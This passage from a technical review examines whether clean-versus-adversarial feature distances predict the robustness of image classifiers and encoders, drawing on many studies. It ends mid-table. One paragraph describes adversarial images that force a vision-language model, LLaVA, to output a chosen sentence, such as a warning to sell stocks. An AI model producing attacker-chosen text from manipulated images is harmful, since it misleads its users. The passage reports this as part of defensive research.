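The high scores in the robust networks are harder to interpret. The attack still succeeds on about half of the pictures that the robust CIFAR-10 network would otherwise classify correctly, but CKA measured only in the middle of the network would show almost no sign of that. Cianfarani and colleagues write in their introduction that similarity measures cannot distinguish clean from perturbed features in robust networks, which is too strong given the results from the last ten layers.

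This experiment also bears on using feature comparisons to find the layer where an attack takes effect. CKA falls where the damage becomes large, which may be well after the layer where it begins. CKA responds weakly to modest changes, so a small shift in an early layer could grow through the network and only show up near the output.

Among the robust networks, the order seems to reverse. Cianfarani and colleagues report that clean and adversarial features differ more in larger networks, and suggest that these networks have enough capacity to separate the two kinds of input. The larger networks were also slightly more robust, with accuracies of 38%, 41% and 43% at widths 1, 5 and 10 against attacks made for them. Ranking the networks by feature similarity would therefore tend to put the least robust first, though the differences in accuracy are small.

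The group repeated the comparison for networks trained against other attacks, including L2 changes, Gabor noise and changes to a picture's JPEG compression. Clean and adversarial features were again very similar, except in the network trained against Snow, an attack that adds artificial snowfall. Either that network is less robust to its attack, or it tolerates larger changes in its features. Either way, a CKA threshold that works for L-infinity attacks may not work for others.

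Adversarial images made for one network can be much less effective against another. Images made to fool the robust WRN-28-10 left the ordinary network of the same size with 79% accuracy, while images made for the ordinary network itself reduced its accuracy to 0%. Reusing one network's images to compare many networks would save computation, but feature distances measured on them would probably make the ordinary network look much more robust than it is.

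### Smaller shifts from an unchanged feature extractor

A feature distance can also fall after adversarial training without the features becoming any steadier. In *Fragile Reconstruction*, Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied detectors of AI-generated pictures. These detectors reconstruct a picture with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise, and use the reconstruction error as features. In two of the three detectors tested, a trained classifier uses these features to decide whether the picture is real. The researchers measured the relative L2 distance, ρ, between clean and adversarial features. A 100-step PGD attack with a limit of 8/255 reduced the accuracy of all three detectors to nearly zero. After adversarial training, one of them, LaRE², reached a robust accuracy between 23.1% and 90.3%, depending on which generator had made the fake pictures. Attacks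 on adversarially trained detectors also produced a clearly smaller ρ than attacks on the originals.

Jiang and colleagues' adversarial training updates only the classifier and leaves the feature extractor unchanged. Any given perturbation therefore moves the features exactly as far as before, so the worst-case feature distance cannot have changed. This suggests that adversarial training does not restrict how far an attacker can move the features, as Jiang and colleagues conclude, and that the attack must have chosen a different perturbation because it faced a different classifier. In LaRE², the classifier also receives the image itself, so an attack can succeed partly through the image, without disturbing the reconstruction error as much.

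ρ still moved in the right direction here for monitoring or ranking. But it depends on both the detector and the attack, so it doesn't bound what other attacks can do.

*Robustness-via-Synthesis* (Baytaş and Deb, 2021) raises a different difficulty, because its training method optimizes the distance directly. The method trains two networks against each other. A generator turns random numbers into perturbations and learns to push clean and adversarial features apart, while a classifier learns to label images correctly and keep the two sets of features close. Because the classifier is trained to reduce the distance, a fall during training is not independent evidence that the distance predicts robustness. The distance may also fall because the generator has become worse at finding harmful perturbations.

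Their method uses an optimal transport distance, which compares whole sets of features, like the Wasserstein distance. The distance can therefore be zero even when an attack has swapped the features of two classes.

### Distances that rise during fine-tuning

Some networks become robust while the feature distance grows, which is the most direct evidence against using that distance to monitor training. In *Mitigating Feature Gap for Adversarial Robustness by Feature Disentanglement*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2025) studied adversarial fine-tuning, which takes an ordinary trained network and trains it for a few more epochs on adversarial inputs. They followed plain adversarial fine-tuning and two other methods, AFT+RGKD and ARREST, for 20 epochs. The other two also keep the network's features close to those of the original network.

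After each stage, the researchers measured the L-infinity distance between clean and adversarial features in the last hidden layer. The distance rose overall in all three runs, although in ARREST it fluctuated and fell at first. Zhou and colleagues call this rise abnormal because they expect a robust model to extract similar features from the clean and adversarial versions of an image. They say it also appears in ordinary adversarial training.

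They do not plot robust accuracy over the same epochs, but it probably rose. The networks started from ordinary training, which typically leaves almost no robustness to such attacks. After 20 epochs, ResNet-18 networks trained with these three methods scored between 45.5% and 46.2% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack. The researchers report results only from the last epoch because, in their experience, fine-tuning methods always perform best there. The distance was therefore higher at the end than in earlier epochs that performed worse. Stopping training when the distance began to rise would probably have produced a less robust network.

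AFD, the paper's own method, ends with the smallest of the distances the paper quotes. The table lists these distances alongside the accuracies of ResNet-18 networks under AutoAttack.

| Method | Final L-infinity feature distance | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.236 | 45.48% | 21.96% | 16.76% |
| ARREST | 0.453 | 46.23% | 21.34% | 12.58% |
| AFD | 0.212 | 47.40% | 23.05% | 17.73% |

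Zhou and colleagues do not state which dataset the distances come from, so the comparison is tentative. The methods' order by distance matches their order by robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet. ARREST has nearly twice the distance of plain fine-tuning, but its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 0.75 points higher. Under a 20-step PGD attack it is 0.17 points lower, so the accuracy order depends on the attack. With three methods, a matching order could easily arise by chance.

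Feature scale could explain some or all of the rise. The distances are raw L-infinity values, so features that grew longer during fine-tuning would also have raised them, and Zhou and colleagues give no feature lengths. Scale makes the difference between methods just as uncertain. ARREST ties its features to those of the original network, which may have a different scale. AFD measures its distance after an additional trained linear layer, and its training loss controls the angle of the features but not their length. Dividing each distance by the typical distance between two clean pictures in the same network would remove this uncertainty.

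The features might also move further under attack while the network becomes more robust. Suppose that early in fine-tuning a picture's features lie 0.10 from the nearest class boundary, and an attack moves them 0.15 straight towards it, which changes the prediction. Later the boundary is 0.40 away and the attack moves the features 0.30, so the prediction stays the same. The feature distance has doubled, but it has fallen from 150% to 75% of the distance to the boundary. The fine-tuning runs of Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, described in the previous section, would fit this pattern, because in the penalised runs the distance between clean and adversarial scores grew while the adversarial loss fell.

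Zhou and colleagues read their results differently. In their account, adversarial features contain a useful part and a part that the attack has confused, and fine-tuning leaves the confused part in place. Removing it should therefore close the gap and improve robustness. AFD attempts this in the following way:

1. Pass the adversarial features through two separate linear layers, which give two vectors.
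2. Train the second layer so that its vector predicts the most probable wrong class. This vector stands for the confused part.
3. Push the first vector away from the second.
4. Pull the first vector towards the features that the original network gives to the clean picture.

After training, AFD uses only the first vector and merges that vector's linear layer into the head. AFD beat plain fine-tuning under AutoAttack by 1.9 points with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and by 3.1 points with a larger Wide ResNet.

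These gains are consistent with their reading, but AFD changes several things besides the distance. Steps 2 and 3 alone gave ResNet-18 46.88% on CIFAR-10 and step 4 alone gave 46.81%, compared with 47.40% for all the steps together. Zhou and colleagues do not report feature distances for these partial versions, so we cannot tell whether the gain varies with the distance. They also found that giving more weight to step 4 raised clean accuracy and slightly lowered robust accuracy. Pulling adversarial features harder towards clean ones therefore does not automatically help, although the clean features in step 4 come from the original network.

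### Higher accuracy with the same similarity

Accuracy can also improve while the similarity between clean and altered features barely changes. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) found this in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* when they fine-tuned the vision transformer ViT-B/16 on blurred or noisy ImageNet pictures. Despite the title, these are common corruptions rather than attacks, because nobody chose the blur or noise to make the model fail. The result cannot show how features behave under the worst allowed change.

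Fine-tuning the model on the strongest blur raised its accuracy on new blurred pictures from 64.9% to 75.3%. This 10.4-point increase is much larger than the sampling error for a test of 1,000 pictures. The gain did not carry over to noisy pictures, and accuracy on unaltered pictures hardly changed.

Gao and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on the output of the second-to-last transformer layer to compare features. They passed each picture and its blurred version through the model and calculated the cosine similarity between the autoencoder's activations for the two, patch by patch. The distribution of similarities was nearly identical before and after fine-tuning. Gao and colleagues suggest that the improvement may have little to do with fundamental changes in what the model represents.

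Another possible explanation is where the similarities were measured. One more transformer layer follows the measured layer, and fine-tuning could have made that layer or the head better at using blurred features. The similarities also compare patches, while the model classifies a picture from a separate summary vector called the class token. A change in the class token could greatly affect the classification without changing the average patch. Consistent with this, when the final head was applied to the class token at each layer, the fine-tuned models reached the correct class in earlier layers.

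A flat similarity curve therefore does not mean that training has stopped helping. The experiment supports this only for blur and noise, but the possible explanations, such as a better head or changes in later layers, could also apply to adversarial inputs.

### Comparing a purified picture with the right reference

*Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Yuezhang and Wei, 2025) shows that the same defence can have a large or a small distance depending on what researchers compare. The paper studies diffusion purification, which adds noise to a picture, removes it with a diffusion model and gives the result to an ordinary classifier, in the hope that the adversarial change disappears with the noise. Yuezhang and Wei tested three versions on CIFAR-10 with adversarial changes limited to 8/255. They ran each version for five different numbers of steps, which gave 15 systems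 with the same classifier.

The first test used features from CLIP, an outside network that learned to match pictures with captions. It measured the cosine distance between the CLIP features of the clean picture and those of the adversarial picture, before and after purification. If closeness to the clean picture made purification work, the more robust systems should have reduced this distance most. The table shows the results for DDPM, a standard version of the purification procedure.

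| Purification steps | Robust accuracy | Change in CLIP distance | Compression rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | −0.029 | 0.552 |
| 20 | 1.0% | −0.025 | 0.420 |
| 50 | 8.6% | −0.008 | 0.299 |
| 100 | 23.7% | +0.016 | 0.231 |
| 150 | 35.3% | +0.033 | 0.201 |

With more steps, robust accuracy rose, and so did the distance between the picture's CLIP features and those of the clean picture. Yuezhang and Wei conclude that there is no consistent monotonic relation between this distance and robustness, because the three versions do not fall on one curve. In one version, 50 steps reduced the CLIP distance by 0.010 and gave 18.5% robust accuracy, while in another, 150 steps increased it by 0.013 and gave 15.6%. Across the 15 systems, however, the rank correlation between robust accuracy and the increase in CLIP distance is about 0.87. This is the opposite of what we would expect if smaller distances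 meant greater robustness.

The Fréchet Inception distance measures how far apart the features of two whole sets of pictures are. For DDPM, this distance fell as robust accuracy rose. For a version that only removes noise, without adding any first, it fell from 0.192 to 0.150 and then rose to 0.201, while robust accuracy rose throughout, from 0.6% to 43.0%.

The CLIP measurement compares a purified adversarial picture with an unpurified clean one. Purification alters clean pictures too, and more steps alter them more, so the distance includes changes unrelated to the attack. In pixel space, purification with DDPM at 100 steps increased the average L2 distance between the adversarial pictures and the original clean ones from 1.08 to 3.64.

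The choice of reference matters even more because purification uses fresh random noise each time. When Yuezhang and Wei purified slightly altered copies of a picture with different noise for each copy, the copies' average distance from their common centre grew from 1.00 to 3.28. When they used the same noise for every copy, the distance shrank to 0.24. A fair measurement therefore has to use the same noise for the clean and the altered picture.

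They defined the compression rate accordingly. If f is the purification procedure with its randomness fixed, x₀ a clean picture and η a small change, the rate is

‖f(x₀ + η) − f(x₀)‖ / ‖η‖

In the terms used for other networks, f is the feature extractor and the classifier is the head. Ranking the 15 systems by compression rate gives almost the same order as ranking them by robust accuracy. The only exceptions are two pairs of neighbours that swap places and a tie at 0.1%.

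Yuezhang and Wei used the compression rate to predict robust accuracy. They found the smallest attack that fools the classifier on each purified clean picture. With a compression rate of 0.231, an attack of size 8/255 should affect the classifier roughly like one of size 1.8/255, so the predicted robust accuracy is the share of pictures that need an attack larger than 1.8/255. For the three versions at 100 steps, the predictions were 26.0%, 40.9% and 10.6%, and the measured values were 23.7%, 34.9% and 10.9%.

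Yuezhang and Wei estimated the compression rate with random noise, which is usually a poor substitute for an attack. It probably works here because purification shrinks changes in most directions, so a random change is fairly representative. An attacker can still look for the directions that shrink least, which may be why one prediction was six points too high. They mention uneven compression as a possible cause.

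The success also depends on conditions that are rare elsewhere. All 15 systems share one classifier, so the distances to its class boundaries stay much the same, and they all produce images on the same pixel scale. Two separately trained networks have different classifier heads and different feature scales.

How robustness is measured matters as much as which feature distance is used. DDPM at 100 steps had 71.9% accuracy under PGD when the attack and the test used different random noise, but only 23.7% when both used the same noise. A feature distance that correlated well with accuracy measured using different noise would mainly predict how much the randomness hinders the attacker.

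### Indicators built from the layout of classes

Some related indicators use only clean images. They measure how tightly a network groups the images of each class and how far apart the groups lie. These indicators take little computation, but they are not feature distances in the sense used so far, because they don't measure how far an attack moves an input's features.

Song, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *RDI*, propose one called the Robustness Difference Index. They group clean test pictures by the class that the network predicts and calculate two averages. IntraD is the average distance from a picture's features to the centre of its class, and InterD is the average distance from the class centres to their common centre. The index is

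RDI = (InterD − IntraD) / max(InterD, IntraD)

and ranges from −1 to 1. If the class centres lie 10 from the common centre and pictures lie 4 from their class centre, RDI is 0.6. Neither the scale of the features nor a shared offset affects it.

Song and colleagues compared it with ROBY, an older indicator that combines similar distances but rescales them separately within each model. A lower ROBY is supposed to mean a more robust model. The table gives their CIFAR-10 results, with accuracy averaged over four attacks.

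| Network | Clean accuracy | ROBY | RDI | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 81.3% | 0.439 | 0.395 | 8.9% |
| ResNet-101 | 83.4% | 0.384 | 0.432 | 16.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 84.2% | 0.506 | 0.442 | 18.8% |
| DenseNet-121 | 84.0% | 0.489 | 0.445 | 20.3% |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.1% | 0.440 | 0.475 | 21.8% |
| AlexNet | 80.8% | 0.413 | 0.485 | 25.2% |

ROBY ranks ResNet-101 first, although that network has the second-lowest accuracy under attack. RDI ranks the networks in the same order as the attacks do on all five image datasets and the one speech dataset tested, with five to seven networks on each. RDI took 4.4 seconds on average, compared with 133 seconds for a PGD attack.

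However, the attacks were weak. On CIFAR-10 the limit was 0.1 (about 25/255), but PGD took only ten steps of 0.0025, which together can move a pixel by at most 0.025, a quarter of the limit. The six networks in the table had no adversarial training, so a stronger attack would probably bring their robust accuracy close to zero, leaving almost no differences for RDI to predict.

On some datasets, clean accuracy ranks the networks by robustness about as well as RDI does. The six CIFAR-100 networks have the same order by clean accuracy, RDI and accuracy under attack. On Tiny-ImageNet, ordering the seven networks by clean accuracy misplaces only one neighbouring pair. Clean accuracy does not explain the CIFAR-10 result, where AlexNet has the lowest clean accuracy and the highest accuracy under attack.

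Song and colleagues also trained networks adversarially, and almost all of these had a higher RDI than their ordinary counterparts. This agrees with Balogh and Jelasity's clustering account, in which robust networks keep adversarial inputs within the right group. But RDI depends only on the features of clean inputs, so it cannot show whether adversarial inputs stay in that group. Two networks could have the same RDI because they give identical features to every clean test picture, even if an attack moves those features far in one network and hardly at all in the other.

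In an earlier study, *Estimating the Robustness of Classification Models by the Structure of the Learned Feature-Space*, Ho, Pfreundt and colleagues (2021) examined 12 ImageNet models and found distances within and between classes unsuitable as a direct indicator of robustness. Their measure subtracts raw distances, and the models have between 192 and 4,096 features, so differences in scale may partly explain why their conclusion is less favourable than that of the RDI study. The two studies also measured different kinds of robustness, since Ho and colleagues focused on common corruptions such as fog and blur.

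Ho and colleagues proposed cluster purity instead. A clustering algorithm groups the features of clean pictures without using the labels, and purity is the share of pictures that belong to the most common class in their group. They divided each model's purity by its clean accuracy and compared the result with the share of clean accuracy that the model keeps on corrupted pictures. The R-squared was 0.87, so a straight line accounts for 87% of the variation between the models.

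Both quantities in this comparison have clean accuracy in the denominator, which can create some correlation on its own. The headline figure is for corruptions, so it gives little reason to expect the same accuracy against an attacker who searches for the most harmful change. The models are also ordinary ones from 2021 or earlier, so the result is not evidence about ranking adversarially trained models.

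### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement between studies comes from how widely the compared models differ in robust accuracy. Cianfarani and colleagues compared networks that differ by 44 percentage points, a gap that even a rough measure can detect. The fine-tuning methods of Zhou and colleagues differ by less than two points on CIFAR-10, which is too little for a measure that also varies with feature scale. A distance can separate ordinary from robust networks perfectly and still order the robust ones at random, so a high correlation pooled over both groups is weak evidence that the distance ranks networks correctly within either group.

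The experiments also leave out the most robust models, which people would most want to rank. The robust CIFAR-10 networks of Cianfarani and Zhou reach at most about 52% accuracy under attack, more than 20 percentage points below the best network on RobustBench. It is still unknown whether any feature distance can rank networks near the top of that leaderboard.

The similarity between clean and adversarial features depends on the layer, so a study that reports high similarity in robust networks and one that reports a growing gap in the last hidden layer may both describe the same network accurately. In the early layers, even an ordinary network has similar clean and adversarial features, so a comparison there would show little difference between a network with no robustness and one with a good deal of it. In the last ten layers, the robust network's clean and adversarial features diverge as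 well.

Scale matters most for comparisons over time, because the length of a network's features need not stay constant during training. Of the distances compared here, the raw L-infinity distance used by Zhou and colleagues is the most sensitive to scale. Growth in feature length alone could make it rise where CKA or a relative distance would not.

Normalizing feature distances for scale does not account for differences between classifier heads. The compression rate predicted robust accuracy because Yuezhang and Wei combined it with the size of the smallest attack that fools the classifier. For networks with different heads, the corresponding quantity is the feature shift divided by the distance to the nearest class boundary.

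## What happens when a model is trained to keep the distance small

Robust networks often have smaller feature distances than ordinary ones, so a natural step is to train a network to keep the distance small. This sometimes makes the network more robust. It also makes the distance a less useful indicator of robustness, because training can reduce the distance in several ways, and only some of them make the network harder to fool.

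Suppose researchers train a network to reduce its feature distance under a ten-step attack, and the distance falls from 3 to 0.3. The features may have become more stable, but the distance would also fall if the network shrank all its features tenfold and enlarged the head's weights to compensate. The loss surface may also have changed so that ten steps no longer find the harmful input changes, or the network may give different pictures nearly the same features, which loses information. A small distance is better evidence of robustness in a network trained for something else, because that training doesn't reward these shortcuts.

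### The objective and its three choices

Most methods add a penalty to the classification loss:

min_θ E [ L(f(x'), y) + λ · D( g(x + δ*), g(x) ) ]

Here x' is the clean or the adversarial input, depending on the method, D is a distance such as squared L2, δ* is the change an attack found, and λ is the weight of the penalty.

The choice of attack matters most, because the penalty acts only on the changes that the attack finds. The attack can maximise either the classification loss or the feature distance itself, and one that maximises the loss can miss most of the possible feature shift. Even more of the shift goes unpenalised if the attack runs for only a few steps, aims at one particular wrong class or targets a different network.

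The second choice is which layer to match. Some methods match the head's output scores instead of the features. The penalty then ignores feature shifts that do not change the scores, and a network cannot reduce it by shrinking the features and enlarging the head's weights. Matching features penalises those harmless shifts too, but it can help any head added later, whereas scores exist for only one task.

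Finally, the clean features g(x) can change during training or stay fixed. If they come from the network being trained, it can reduce the penalty by shrinking all its features. If they come from a frozen copy of the original network, shrinking moves the features away from their fixed reference. For example, a clean feature vector that shrinks from length 10 to length 1 ends up 9 away from its reference. However, a frozen copy also prevents the network from learning better clean features than the original had.

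### Adversarial logit pairing

The best-known failure is adversarial logit pairing, which matches scores ("logit" is another name for a class score). Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, proposed it when nobody had yet scaled PGD adversarial training to ImageNet. They argued that adversarial training teaches a network to call an attacked cat a cat, but gives no sign that the attacked picture resembles one particular clean picture. Their method adds this information. For a batch of m pictures, it minimises

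J + (λ/m) Σ_i D( f(x_i), f(x_i + δ_i) )

where J is the usual adversarial training loss, computed on both clean and adversarial pictures, and D is an L2 loss.

With a limit of 16/255, Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% robust accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 3.9% for the same network after adversarial training without the penalty. A second architecture reached 30.2%. They used only targeted attacks, which try to produce a particular wrong class, because an untargeted attack on ImageNet may only turn one dog breed into a similar one.

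However, the attacks ran for at most ten steps of at most 2/255 each. They could therefore move a pixel by at most 20/255, barely more than the limit, which left little room to correct steps in the wrong direction. Kannan and colleagues did warn that they had no proof of robustness and that later attacks might succeed.

Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) attacked the released ImageNet model under the same threat model in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*. A targeted attack reduced its accuracy to 0.6% and made it output the attacker's chosen class for 98.6% of the pictures. An untargeted attack reduced its accuracy to 0.1%. An ordinary network also scores roughly 0% at this perturbation limit, so the penalty had added almost no robustness.

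Raising the number of PGD steps in the released test code from 20 to 100 lowered the accuracy significantly, so no new kind of attack was needed. Engstrom and colleagues then ran their own version of PGD for up to 1,000 steps.

They also criticised the training objective for using a targeted attack, which looked for changes that made one chosen wrong class more likely rather than changes that most increased the loss on the correct class. The released model had also learned to classify from clean images only, although the original proposal mainly recommended a mixture of clean and adversarial images.

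Kannan's group acknowledged the result but said that the published figures came from other, unreleased models, so the 0.6% does not strictly refute the 27.9%. But Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, found the same problem in another released model, which Kannan's group had fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet. Its accuracy was 31.8% under a ten-step attack and 3.6% under 400 larger steps with 100 random restarts. Given these two failures, the unreleased models would probably have failed under stronger attacks too.

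### How gradient masking produces false robustness

The penalty's weak point is the search for δ*, because PGD can get stuck on a small local peak of the loss surface. Suppose one allowed change would move a picture's scores by 5 and alter the prediction, but a ten-step PGD attack gets stuck at a change that moves them by only 0.1. The penalty uses the 0.1, so it doesn't train the model to resist the harmful change. A bumpy surface that traps the attack can even have a lower penalty than a smooth one that leads the attack to the harmful change, so training can make the surface bumpier.

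This is gradient masking, where harmful changes still exist but following the slope of the loss does not lead to them. Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss around individual pictures and found that, close to the picture, the released model's loss was sometimes lower and bumpier than an ordinary network's. Attacks needed more steps but still succeeded.

Mosbach and colleagues showed how large the effect can be by testing two methods from the original proposal that need less computation. Clean logit pairing penalises differences between the scores of two random clean pictures, which usually belong to different classes. Logit squeezing penalises large scores. Both add random noise to the training pictures, but neither uses an attack. The table shows accuracy on MNIST with a limit of 76.5/255.

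| Training method | 40 small steps, one start | 200 large steps, one start | 200 large steps, 10,000 starts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 70.6% | 39.0% | 5.0% |
| Clean logit pairing | 62.4% | 29.1% | 4.1% |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 92.7% | 88.0% |

Restarts matter because some searches succeed from only a few starting points. If 1% of starting points lead to a harmful change, a single search will almost certainly fail, but at least one of 300 searches will succeed about 95% of the time. Mosbach and colleagues found images for which only a small fraction of the 10,000 starting points worked.

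They also tried SPSA, an attack that estimates the slope from the model's outputs instead of computing it. With one starting point, it left the logit-squeezing model at 54.1% accuracy. SPSA is still a local search, so it too can get stuck on a bumpy surface.

### Matching groups of features

Some defences compare groups of features instead of pairs. Bashivan, Bayat and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Feature Desensitization*, trained a discriminator, a small network that tries to tell clean features from adversarial ones. (Their method is unrelated to the feature-disentanglement method AFD in the previous section.) For each batch, they:

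1. Run an attack on the pictures.
2. Update the feature extractor and head to classify the clean pictures.
3. Update the discriminator to separate clean from adversarial features.
4. Update the feature extractor so that the discriminator takes adversarial features for clean ones.

The discriminator also receives the correct class, so it compares attacked images of horses with clean images of horses. This lets it detect an attack that swaps the features of horses and frogs, which it would miss if it compared the two sets without labels.

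The idea comes from a bound in domain adaptation, the study of models that have to work on a different kind of data from the data they learned from:

adversarial error ≤ clean error + d/2 + c

where d measures how well a discriminator can separate the two sets of features, and c does not depend on the head. In one trained network, the estimated d rose and fell with the gap between adversarial and clean error, even for types of attack that the discriminator had not seen. However, the comparison included attacks of different sizes, and a larger attack naturally increases both quantities.

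The table gives results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a limit of about 8/255.

| Training method | Clean accuracy | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.9% | 40.1% | 36.1% |
| TRADES | 81.9% | 53.3% | 43.5% |
| Adversarial Feature Desensitization | 86.0% | 59.4% | 37.3% |

The new method beats TRADES by 6 points under PGD but trails it by 6 points under AutoAttack. AutoAttack is the more independent test because all three networks were trained on an adaptive version of PGD. The new method's 22-point drop between the two attacks suggests that part of its apparent gain came from gradient masking. The remaining improvement over adversarial training is about one point at the same clean accuracy.

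Bashivan and colleagues also tested the simplest version, which adds the average feature distance to the classification loss. This helped on MNIST, giving about 80% robust accuracy, but it protected only weakly against stronger or unfamiliar attacks. The discriminator version did much better, reaching 97.7% under PGD and 90.1% under AutoAttack.

*Adversarial Feature Alignment* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2024) focuses on how the classes are laid out in feature space. Its inner attack moves a picture's features away from their own class and towards the others, and training then pulls them back. The method does not require the features to return to their exact clean position, so they can still move within their own class's area.

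Their reasoning starts from a classifier that gives each picture the class of its nearest training picture. Suppose that pictures of the same class are at most 2R apart and pictures of different classes are at least 2r apart. If r is greater than R, the nearest training picture always has the right class. We can extend this to an attack that moves a test picture's features by at most d. The nearest picture of its own class is then at most 2R + d away, and every picture of another class is at least 2r − d away, so the prediction stays correct if d < r − R.

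Park and colleagues report higher robust accuracy than earlier contrastive methods, which also learn by pulling some images' features together and pushing others apart. Clean accuracy was 1.86 points lower than with ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and 8.91 points lower on CIFAR-100. Combining the method with TRADES and synthetic images improved the results further, but the combined results do not show how much the alignment itself contributed.

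### Encoders that serve many tasks

A worst-case feature objective makes the most sense for an encoder, a feature extractor that people reuse for many tasks. CLIP, for example, matches pictures with text. It can classify pictures into new categories given only the category names, and many vision-language models use it to process images. A defence designed for one list of classes may not protect these uses.

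Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, therefore fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder with a method called FARE, which uses no labels. For each picture x, it minimises

max_{‖z − x‖_∞ ≤ ε} ‖g(z) − g₀(x)‖₂²

where g is the new encoder and g₀ is a frozen copy of the original. The inner attack maximises the feature distance directly.

For a given picture, let B be the square root of this maximum. The unchanged picture is one of the allowed values of z, so its new features are at most B from the original ones. By the triangle inequality, an attack can move the new features by at most 2B. A linear head fitted to the original features will keep its original prediction under any allowed attack if B is smaller than the distance from the original features to the head's nearest boundary. The same B applies to every such head, including those built later. In practice, a ten-step PGD attack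 gives only a lower bound on B, so the trained encoder has no robustness guarantee.

The main alternative, TeCoA, fine-tunes CLIP on adversarial ImageNet images and their labels. Its loss depends on the text features of the ImageNet classes, so it can distort the features that other classes need. The loss also doesn't depend on the length of the image vectors, even though vision-language models use that length. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) likewise describes FARE as a response to overfitting in TeCoA.

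The table compares encoders trained with a limit of 4/255. The first three columns are averages over 13 datasets not used in fine-tuning. The attacks were two of the four in AutoAttack, run for 100 steps each. They targeted the classification, not the feature distance used in training.

| Encoder | Clean | Attacked, 2/255 | Attacked, 4/255 | ImageNet, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
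| TeCoA | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% | 44.3% |
| FARE | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% | 33.3% |

FARE improves on the original encoder. On new datasets, its clean accuracy is 7 points higher than TeCoA's, and its robust accuracy at 4/255 is nearly the same. On ImageNet, whose labels TeCoA was trained on, TeCoA's robust accuracy is 11 points higher than FARE's.

Schlarmann and colleagues also put the new encoder into LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures, without retraining the rest of LLaVA. They tried to make it output an exact sentence, such as a warning to sell one's stocks. They used 10,000 attack steps because 500 had been much less successful. With a limit of 4/255, the attack succeeded in all 150 attempts with the original encoder and in none with FARE. But FARE did not make LLaVA fully robust. When they tried only to spoil its captions, its score on a standard captioning test fell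 from 102.4 to 40.9 with FARE and from 115.5 to 3.1 with the original encoder.

The objective doesn't control the margin, which also depends on the head and can greatly affect robustness. At 4/255, the FARE encoder keeps about three quarters of its clean accuracy on Caltech101, a dataset of varied objects (84.7% to 64.1%), but only a fifth on Stanford Cars, where the task is to identify the exact car model (63.8% to 12.7%). A likely reason is that images lie much closer to the boundaries between similar car models than to those between, say, a piano and a butterfly, though other differences between the pictures may also contribute.

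### When the test attack leaves out part of the defence

A feature distance can look excellent because the attack targeted a different model, as happens in *Robustness Tokens* (Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy, 2025). The paper proposes a defence for vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of vectors called tokens. It adds ten learned tokens to this sequence in DINOv2, an image encoder trained without labels, and leaves the original weights unchanged. The added tokens are trained to keep the features of both clean and attacked pictures close to the original clean features.

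For the base-sized model, the cosine similarity between clean and adversarial features rose from 0.05 to 0.92. ImageNet accuracy rose from 0.0% to 50.0% under PGD and from 0.9% to 46.4% under AutoAttack, while clean accuracy fell only from 83.4% to 83.1%.

However, all these attacks targeted the original model without the tokens, because Pulfer and colleagues assume that the tokens stay secret. The similarity of 0.92 was therefore measured on changes designed for another model, and attacks designed for the defended model could lower it much further. Cianfarani and colleagues found that even an ordinary network can look robust to images made for another network.

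The tokens may still be useful against an attacker who has only the public model. But Pulfer and colleagues acknowledge that attackers might train their own tokens, which takes fewer than 200 steps with eight images each. The paper's attacks were also milder than the stated limit of 8/255 suggests, because a second limit, on overall distortion, kept the root-mean-square pixel change to about 2.55/255.

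Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Closed-Loop Bidirectional Prompting for Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models*, also keep CLIP's weights unchanged. Their defence uses the text features of the class names to adjust how CLIP processes the image, then uses the image features to adjust the text. It repeats this for 32 randomly altered copies of the image and combines the predictions.

The training loss contains no feature distance, so a smaller distance would be better evidence of robustness here than in methods that target it. On DTD, a dataset of textures, attacks moved the features of most pictures less than they did in the original CLIP. Robust accuracy also looked impressive. With 16 training pictures per class, it averaged 65.1% over 11 datasets under a 100-step PGD attack at 1/255, compared with 34.6% for the next best method.

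But the random copies add noise to the gradient that ordinary PGD follows at each step. EOT-PGD, a stronger attack, averages the gradient over several random draws. The table shows robust accuracy on DTD at the same limit for one version trained on 16 DTD pictures per class and another trained only on ImageNet.

| Attack | Trained on DTD | Trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, one start | 57.6% | 39.0% |
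| PGD, eight starts | 37.8% | not reported |
| EOT-PGD, four draws per step | 19.3% | 28.7% |

The version trained on DTD looks better under ordinary PGD and worse under EOT-PGD. Liu and colleagues argue that the gains are not due to masked gradients, because their method still beats R-TPT, an earlier defence that also uses random copies. This is a good argument for the ImageNet version, which leads R-TPT by 16 points under EOT-PGD, but a weaker one for the DTD version, which leads by only 2 points.

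Steadier features also seem to explain only part of the measured robustness. At 4/255 under ordinary PGD, accuracy on DTD was 10.3% with one random copy and 47.2% with four. The same defence scored only 19.3% against EOT-PGD, even though that attack could make changes only a quarter as large.

### What separates real gains from false ones

A distance penalty can give real robustness if the attack used in training is strong enough. Mosbach and colleagues tested this by training networks with and without adversarial logit pairing, using clean images, adversarial images or an even mixture for the classification loss. The table shows accuracy under their strongest PGD attack, first without pairing and then with it. The perturbation limit was 76.5/255 on MNIST and 16/255 on the other two datasets.

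| Pictures in the classification loss | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
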